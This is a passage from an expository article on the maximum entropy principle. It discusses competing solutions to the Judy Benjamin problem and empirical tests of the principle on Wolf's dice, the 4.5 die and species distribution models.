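The popular answer is correct if towers are as common in Blue as they are on average in Red. The entropy answer is correct if s = 0.6^(3/4) × 0.2^(1/4) = 0.456, a weighted geometric mean of the two Red figures. It is hard to see why water towers would be distributed that way. In the limiting case where no patrol in the Red Second Company area passes a tower, Williams's answer of 2/3 is correct only if towers are as common in Blue as in the Red Headquarters area.

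Judy doesn't know s. To average over its possible values, she needs a prior over what the officer might have learned, and the message doesn't include one. So the story tests whether a person can learn from a constraint without a model of the evidence behind it. Minimising relative entropy requires no such model. In van Fraassen's version, Judy treats the message as the only constraint on her new beliefs. Grove and Halpern compare this to being ordered to make her beliefs fit the message. They prefer to treat the message as a true statement about what headquarters believes, so that she can condition on having heard it.

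### Conditioning on headquarters' beliefs

To do this, Grove and Halpern describe headquarters' beliefs by four probabilities, one for each quadrant. Judy doesn't know them and starts with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of four. She trusts headquarters, so her own probability for a quadrant is the average of the probabilities she thinks headquarters might give it, initially 1/4. Grove and Halpern also assume that headquarters would always have reported its odds within Red and nothing else.

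Under the uniform distribution, headquarters' odds within Red are independent of its probability for Blue. Judy's probability for Blue therefore stays at 1/2 whatever odds she hears. Seidenfeld had presented a similar analysis in lectures.

Their answer to Williams relies on rounding. Headquarters can't announce a probability with infinite precision, so "the probability is 1" means that the Red Second Company area has at most a tiny share of Red's probability. Conditioning on this leaves Blue at 1/2. If Judy instead learned that headquarters gave the area at most a tiny probability overall, Blue would rise to 2/3. Both descriptions converge on the same event with probability zero but give different results, as the strip and the wedge did in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. When headquarters is nearly sure of Blue, requiring the area to have a small share of Red's probability is much stricter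 than requiring it to have a small probability overall, so the first description gives such cases less weight.

Grove and Halpern admit that other assumptions are possible. As with the cube, what counts as uniform depends on the choice of variables. If the officer could have sent different messages, his choice of this one might also be informative. For example, Judy might reason that he began with the most important fact he had.

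McCutcheon finds Grove and Halpern's prior very unrealistic. It makes headquarters' probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, although an officer with good evidence that the patrol is in Red would give Blue a probability close to zero. The prior also does not reflect how much the officer is likely to know. These are good objections to the prior, but not to the method. Grove and Halpern themselves conclude that there is probably no satisfactory mechanical rule that spares people from thinking about where their information came from.

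### Learning a conditional

Douven and Romeijn seek a rule that respects the judgement that the message is irrelevant to Red. They require that the odds within Red become 3 to 1, that Red keep its probability, and that the conditional probabilities within Blue and within each Red area stay the same. Jeffrey's rule then applies directly, with probabilities of 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for the Red Headquarters area and 1/8 for the Red Second Company area, which determine all the others. Richard Bradley had proposed the same procedure in 2005 under the name Adams conditioning.

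A distance rule also gives this result. If Judy minimises relative entropy in the opposite direction, Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), the part that depends on b is

−½ log b − ½ log(1 − b),

which is smallest at b = 1/2 for any q strictly between 0 and 1. For q = 1 the quantity is infinite whatever b is, so this rule has no answer in Williams's case.

Douven and Romeijn reply to Williams that learning "if A, then B" is not the same as ruling out "A and not B". In one example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they can't have drinks at the hotel if it rains tomorrow. Sarah rules out rain together with drinks, but she has no reason to think rain less probable. In another example, Kate doubts that Henry could shoot anyone. She then hears that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, so she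 becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber.

For cases like Kate's, Douven and Romeijn use the Hellinger distance with weights that express how reluctant a person is to change each probability. In a numerical example, Henry is the robber with probability 0.8 and the shooter with probability 0.2. Kate then learns that if he is the robber, the odds are 3 to 1 that he is the shooter. With equal weights, the probability that he is the robber falls to 0.71 and the probability that he is the shooter rises to 0.68. With weights of 100 on the two cases in which he is the shooter, the probability that he is the shooter stays at 0.20 and the probability that he is the robber drops to 0.13. Douven and Romeijn have no rule for setting the weights and suggest that choosing them may be an art. Whoever chooses the weights therefore has to judge what is relevant before applying the formula.

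Jon Williamson, according to McCutcheon, accused them of begging the question, because the 1/2 they defend is among their requirements. McCutcheon doesn't share this complaint but argues that the policy is inconsistent. Take two messages:

- If you are in Red, you are certainly in the Headquarters area.
- If you are not in the Red Headquarters area, you are certainly in Blue.

The reasoning that keeps Red at 1/2 after the first message should also leave the Red Headquarters area at 1/4 after the second, which raises Blue to 3/4. Yet an officer could be instructed to send the first message, or instead the second, exactly when he has excluded the Red Second Company area and nothing else.

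McNamara (2024), in *Learning ‘If’*, offers a theory of conditionals that can be illustrated by drawing the four quadrants from an urn in random order, where the first one drawn is Judy's actual location. "If you are in Red, you are in the Headquarters area" is true if the Red Headquarters area comes before the Red Second Company area. This holds for 12 of the 24 orders, and 6 of those begin with a Blue quadrant, so conditioning on it leaves Blue at 1/2. Conditioning only on Judy not being in the Red Second Company area leaves 18 orders, 12 of which begin with Blue, which gives Williams's 2/3. Using Jeffrey's rule to set the odds of the conditional at 3 to 1 also leaves Blue at 1/2. McNamara proves that this method always agrees with Adams conditioning.

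On this theory, McCutcheon's two messages are different propositions, true in 12 and 16 of the orders respectively, so they may have different effects. McCutcheon holds that Judy must condition on having received a message, not on its meaning. This seems right when she knows the instructions the officer follows. If she knows nothing about them, she may have only the meaning to condition on, though treating every order as equally probable is then a substantial assumption too.

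### Regression to the mean

McCutcheon prefers van Fraassen's approach to the popular answer but thinks it ignores a selection effect. Suppose a poker player has 98% of the chips and the opponent has 2%. If you leave the room and return knowing only that both are still playing, you should give the weaker player more than a 2% chance of winning, because a small stack is easily lost and its survival is evidence in that player's favor.

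In McCutcheon's view, regions of the map behave similarly. If Judy is not in Blue, the officer needs more evidence to exclude all of Blue than he would need to exclude one Red quadrant. So when he has excluded only the Red Second Company area, his not excluding the Red Headquarters area supports that area more strongly than his not excluding Blue supports Blue. In the limiting case, the probability of Blue should therefore rise, but to less than 2/3. If Judy learned only that the officer had not excluded any region, she should lower the probability of Blue slightly below 1/2.

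To estimate the size of the effect, McCutcheon simulated a four-player poker game in which each player starts with $250 and represents a quadrant. In each hand, every remaining player puts in a small random stake and is equally likely to win. The players' shares of the chips stand for the officer's probabilities, which, like the shares, should have no predictable drift. The simulation averages Blue's share over all the moments when the Red players' chips are in a given ratio.

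| Maximum number of hands | Blue when Red's odds are 3 to 1 | Blue when one Red player is out |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| 250,000 | 0.492 | 0.653 |

More hands correspond to an officer who may have learned more. At odds of 3 to 1, this assumption alone determines whether the probability of Blue ends up above or below 1/2. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution, because the story doesn't specify how much Judy should expect the officer to know. The simulation is only one model of how evidence arrives, but it shows that a fairly natural model can produce either answer.

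### Defences of the entropy answer

A probability of 0.533 for Blue can be correct when the evidence is a count of many patrols. Suppose 1,000 patrols each land in a random quadrant, and someone reports that the patrols in Red are split exactly 3 to 1 between the Headquarters and Second Company areas. By the conditional limit theorem, the expected number of patrols in Blue is then about 533. Such an uneven split is less surprising when fewer patrols are in Red, so the report is evidence that fewer than half of them are. Someone who knew only this about one of the patrols should assign a probability of about 0.533 to that patrol being in Blue. The officer, however, was giving his opinion about Judy's patrol, not counting patrols.

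One can also count regions instead of patrols, by dividing the map into many small pieces of equal size and considering every selection that contains three times as many pieces from the Red Headquarters area as from the Red Second Company area. A typical selection includes half of Blue, 61% of the Red Headquarters area and 20% of the Red Second Company area. Blue makes up 0.551 of such a selection, and this share approaches 2/3 as the required ratio grows. The argument supports the direction of the entropy answer but not its exact value. It also depends on giving all selections equal weight, as the counting argument for the die does with sequences.

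Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends Judy's reasoning differently. In his view she is exercising "epistemic charity" towards the officer, by assuming that his report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. If so, the entropy answer is reasonable for a listener with grounds to make that assumption. But the assumption is a substantial belief about the informant, and Jaynes meant his rule to avoid adding information that the reasoner doesn't have. Judy's patrol has little reason to believe that the officer had finished, because the radio died in the middle of the conversation.

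McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019) examined the example that had led Vasudevan to this interpretation and a new one in which Douven and Romeijn's rule, which uses relative entropy in the opposite direction, is better. He used both to give a different account of what the entropy answer implicitly assumes. Examples can be found for both rules because the officer's message leaves open what the evidence implies about Blue, while a detailed enough example settles it, as the proportion of water towers does.

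## Tests on dice and other data

Stories like Judy Benjamin's can show that a rule of reasoning leads to odd conclusions, but they can't be checked against what happened, as predictions about real dice and animals can. Such checks rarely test the maximum entropy principle alone, because every prediction also depends on the constraints and the reference measure. If a prediction fails, any of the three may be at fault, and even if it succeeds, a rival rule with the same constraints might have done as well.

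### Wolf's dice

In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. Jaynes analysed the results for one of the dice. Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, follows the analysis step by step and recommends it as a pattern for experimental work in general. The last two columns of the table give maximum entropy distributions with one and two constraints.

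| Face | Throws | Frequency | Average score only | Both of Jaynes's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.193 |

A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53. Wolf's die showed a 6 about 599 more times than that. Jaynes measured the misfit by 2N times the entropy shortfall, the quantity in his concentration theorem. Wolf's counts give a misfit of 271 to a fair die. A fair die would typically give about 5 by chance, and the probability of a value as large as 271 is around 10⁻⁵⁶. *Wolf's Dice* rejects the fair die with a Bayesian comparison that does not use entropy. The observed counts are about 10⁵⁰ times as probable if all loadings are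 equally likely beforehand as they are if the die is fair.

Jaynes then proposed two imperfections in the die. The maker hollows out the spots, which removes more ivory from the 6 than from the 1 on the opposite side. The 6 side is therefore lighter and tends to land facing up. This suggests a constraint on the average score, which was 3.598 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The other imperfection comes from cutting the cube, since the last cut is likely to leave one dimension slightly different from the other two. The faces 3 and 4, which are opposite each other, together came up in 28.7% of the throws instead of the expected 33.3%, so Jaynes inferred that the die was longer in that direction and used their combined share as his second constraint.

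With both constraints, the maximum entropy distribution makes each face 3.2% more probable than the one below it, then multiplies the probabilities of 3 and 4 by 0.81. The misfit falls from 271 to 9.4. The average score alone leaves a misfit of 204, and the share of 3s and 4s alone leaves 72. Someone who knew only the average of Wolf's throws, as in the problem of the loaded die, would have predicted that 3s and 4s were more common than 1s and 2s, but 3s and 4s were the rarest faces.

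The remaining misfit of 9.4 is small, but with two constraints, which leave three degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce one this large only about 2.5% of the time. Rau takes this as a sign of a further, very small imperfection. Jaynes had at first argued for five degrees of freedom, which would raise the probability to about 9%, but he later called that argument "hastily concocted". While checking the old calculations in 1979, he noticed "quite by accident" that N times the shortfall was always half the chi-squared statistic, which led him to the concentration theorem.

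Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, applies a stricter standard to the same data. Under an approximate Bayesian rule, an extra constraint is worth adding only if it lowers the misfit by much more than log N, about 10 here. Jaynes's two constraints lower it by 262, an average of 131 each. The three further constraints needed for an exact fit would lower it by only 9, an average of 3 each, so this rule retains Jaynes's model.

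Jaynes chose his constraints after seeing the data. He could have predicted the effect of the spots in advance, but he chose the 3–4 direction because those faces came up less often. This freedom can't explain the good fit. There were only three directions to choose from, and the constraint on 3s and 4s lowers the misfit by 199, far more than the best of three chance effects would. The physical explanations are less certain than the fit, since other defects could have produced the same averages. Measuring the die would have tested these explanations better.

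The fit is also weak evidence for maximising entropy. Minimising the sum of squared probabilities under the same two constraints gives a misfit of 10.7, hardly worse than the 9.4 from maximising entropy. The two rules nearly agree because the exponential formula is almost a straight line when a die is close to fair. A Bayesian can find the same imperfections without either rule. One model makes 3 and 4 equally probable, 2 and 5 equally probable, and 2 and 5 together as probable as 1 and 6 together. Its two unknowns are the combined probability of 3 and 4 and how 1 and 6 divide their share. The observed counts are about 6,000 times as probable under this model as under one that treats all loadings as equally likely. The analysis owes most of its success to Jaynes's guesses about how people make dice.

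### From a sample average to an expected value

Jaynes treated the observed averages as exact expected values. This hardly matters with 20,000 throws, because their average is rarely more than 0.025 away from the die's true mean, but it matters a great deal with short records. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls any method of turning data into constraints a constraint rule. He found Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and investigated several other rules, which lead to very different probabilities. He also argued that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning.

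The usual rule can go badly wrong on small records. If the record is one toss with an average of 5, the toss was a 5, but the maximum entropy distribution with an expected score of 5 gives a 5 a probability of only 0.255 and a 6 a probability of 0.478. If two tosses average 5, neither can have been a 1, 2 or 3, but the same distribution gives those faces a total probability of 0.13. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* considers the reply that the user should have added these impossibilities as constraints. The reply is fair, but conditioning on the average excludes the impossible faces without the user having to notice them first.

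One alternative is to require only that the expected score lie within two standard errors of the average. If 100 tosses average 4.5, this range is about 4.2 to 4.8. The maximum entropy distribution then has a mean of 4.2, the end closest to 3.5, and the probabilities are

0.082, 0.105, 0.135, 0.173, 0.222, 0.284.

A 6 now has a probability of 0.284 instead of 0.347. If the average of 4.5 had come from only eight tosses, the range would include 3.5, and each face would get 1/6. Using a range seems more sensible than ignoring the number of tosses, but the choice of two standard errors is a convention.

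Rau uses a compromise between the earlier expectation and the data. In his example, an experimenter expects the molecules from a source to have a temperature of 100 kelvins. Measurements on 12,000 molecules give a mean energy that corresponds to 110 kelvins, and the misfit between their distribution over 25 energy levels and the expected one is 96. Rau sets the weight of the earlier expectation to the number of independent averages divided by the misfit, which is 24/96 = 1/4. Averaging the inverse temperatures with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 gives 107.3 kelvins. The resulting distribution still has the maximum entropy form, but its mean energy differs from the observed mean.

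Jaynes listed three responses to the problem: use the observed values as if they were exact, extend the method to allow for their uncertainty, or add constraints on the variance. He dismissed the second as ad hoc, but *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) defends it as the only one that agrees with the laws of probability.

Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, doubts that anyone knows an expected value, which is a property of a probability distribution and not of the thing observed. He therefore treats it as unknown and gives it a prior, which produces a mixture of maximum entropy distributions with different expected values. Brewer proves that this mixture also maximises entropy, under a constraint that fixes the whole probability distribution of the average instead of its expected value. For a long series of die tosses, the user would have to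 specify how probable each possible average is. This preserves the principle but requires much of the information Jaynes hoped to do without.

### The 4.5 die with error bars

Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved Jaynes's problem of the 4.5 die by Bayesian estimation. His two answers were the most probable set of six probabilities and the average of all possible sets, weighted by how probable each is. He reported that both "depart radically" from the maximum entropy solution and are "much more probable". The second claim is unsurprising for the first answer, because the most probable set under a prior is bound to be more probable than Jaynes's under that same prior.

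How far the Bayesian answer departs from Jaynes's also depends on the prior. With all loadings equally likely and a very long record, the average answer gives a 6 a probability of 0.342, close to Jaynes's 0.347. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* describes two priors that both favour dice that are nearly fair. One weights each loading roughly by the number of sequences with those proportions, and for a long enough record it reproduces the maximum entropy distribution. The other has a density proportional to a high power of the product p₁p₂…p₆. For a long enough record it leads to the distribution that maximises the sum of log p,

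0.071, 0.085, 0.106, 0.140, 0.206, 0.392.

Two Bayesians who both expect a nearly fair die can thus learn the same average, reason correctly, and still differ by 0.045 in the probability they give to a 6 on the next roll.

Besides conditioning, van Enk tried maximising entropy over the possible loadings of the die instead of over its faces. He required only that the expected score, averaged over all loadings, be 4.5, so an individual loading can have a different mean. The solution weights each loading by an exponential function of its mean score. Both methods give a standard deviation for the chance of each face.

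| Face | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over loadings | Its error bar | Error bar from conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.214 | 0.196 |

Van Enk considers it somewhat futile to argue whether the probability of a 6 is 0.347, 0.342 or 0.380 when the error bars are about 0.2. He also thinks error bars would have partly answered the old complaint that Laplace and Jaynes drew precise probabilities from ignorance. But someone setting odds for a single bet must still choose one of the three numbers.

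Experiments could hardly settle the choice. A die that averages 4.5 may show a 6 in 15% or 54% of its tosses and still be within one error bar of the conditioning answer. Distinguishing 0.347 from 0.380 would require long records from about 150 different dice, all averaging 4.5. Even then, the result would depend mostly on how people had loaded the dice.

### Mapping where species live

Ecologists have compared maximum entropy with other methods on a much larger scale than anyone has with dice. Museums and herbaria hold many records of where people have found a species, but few of where they looked and found none. The methods use these sightings, along with maps of climate and terrain, to predict where else the species lives.

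In 2004 Steven Phillips, Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire adapted maximum entropy to this task. They divided a region into small cells and treated each cell as an outcome. The constraints are averages over the cells with sightings, such as average temperature and rainfall, and often averages of squares, products and other functions of such variables. The method then spreads the probability over the map as evenly as these averages allow.

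In 2006 Jane Elith and colleagues compared 16 methods on 226 species from six regions, including Switzerland, New Zealand and Ontario. They fitted each method to sightings alone and tested it on separate surveys that recorded both where a species was present and where it was absent. One of their main measures was the probability that a method scores a random site with the species above a random site without it, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Maximum entropy was among the best methods, along with boosted regression trees, which combine many small decision trees, and a few other recent methods. Older methods, such as one that predicts a species wherever the climate falls within the range of its known sites, did worse.

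In 2022, Roozbeh Valavi and colleagues, including Elith, re-analysed 225 of these species with newer methods and more careful fitting. A combination of several individually tuned models performed best, followed by a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that they had adjusted for the small number of sightings relative to background sites. Maximum entropy and boosted regression trees were still among the best methods.

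This is a good record for the method, and a fairer test than Wolf's die because the researchers evaluated predictions on data not used for fitting. But much of the success comes from the constraints. The software lets each average differ from its observed value by a small margin, as in the example of a die whose expected score may lie anywhere from 4.2 to 4.8. This is mathematically equivalent to fitting an exponential family by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large multipliers, a standard way to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Phillips and Dudík tuned the margins on real data and reported in 2008 that a more flexible set of functions of the environmental variables improved the predictions substantially.

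The choice of reference measure also affected the results. People tend to record species near roads and towns, so sightings partly reflect where people go. Phillips and Dudík found that predictions could improve greatly if the software compared the sightings with places where people had recorded similar species, instead of with random places on the map. Ian Renner and David Warton showed in 2013 that the method is equivalent to a Poisson regression, a common statistical model for counts, so an ecologist can get the same maps without accepting any principle about entropy. None of the rival methods in the 2006 comparison maximised a different entropy under the same constraints, so the ranking is not evidence that Shannon's measure is better than another.

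### Failed predictions

Jaynes welcomed failures like that of the fair die, because the pattern of the misfit suggests where to look for what the reasoner has left out. His historical example was classical statistical mechanics, which predicted that nitrogen kept at constant volume at room temperature should need about 40% more heat per degree than it does. Physicists resolved the discrepancy with quantum theory, in which a molecule's vibrations can have only certain energies. The classical calculation had used the wrong list of possible states, rather than omitting an average.

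Rau compares the search for the die's imperfections with the search for new particles. Physicists at a collider count collision products in different ranges of momentum, test a hypothesis against the counts, and look for a new particle or interaction if the hypothesis fails. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *Popper and Jaynes*, says that he was influenced by a die example in Jaynes's book, in which data contradict a model built from first principles. He rejects a model when it disagrees enough with the data, which he regards as close to Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting hypotheses. In such examples, the data refute a particular set of constraints, and the rule that turned them into probabilities is not questioned.

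Critics object that no data could then refute the rule. Any distribution that gives every face some probability is the maximum entropy distribution for a suitable constraint. Suppose a die with an average of 4.5 followed the straight-line distribution exactly. A follower of Jaynes could say that the expected value of log p, where p is the straight-line probability of each face, had been a constraint all along, and maximising entropy with that constraint gives the straight line. Rau writes that rejecting a hypothesis "means that the chosen set of constraints was not complete". This leaves out the possibility that the constraints were complete and the rule gave a poor estimate from them.

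A defender of maximum entropy can point out that failed predictions don't refute conditioning either, because the Bayesian blames the prior or the model and keeps the rule. But conditioning isn't meant to supply the prior, whereas Jaynes claimed that maximum entropy determines the right probabilities from the stated information. A critic can therefore reasonably ask what would count against his claim.

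Blaming a missing constraint is reasonable when there is other evidence for it. Jaynes's explanation of Wolf's die implies that the die was slightly longer between the 3 and 4 faces, which could be checked with a ruler. A constraint on the expected value of log p for a straight-line die has no such consequence and only restates the frequencies it is supposed to explain.

A test of the rule itself would have to fix the constraints before the outcomes are known. One could then apply Shannon's entropy and alternative entropies to the same constraints in many problems and compare their predictions on new data. Somazzi and Garlaschelli's method is a step towards this, because it estimates the order s of the entropy from observations. If the estimates favoured s = 1, that would be a finding about a class of problems, and data from other problems could overturn it.
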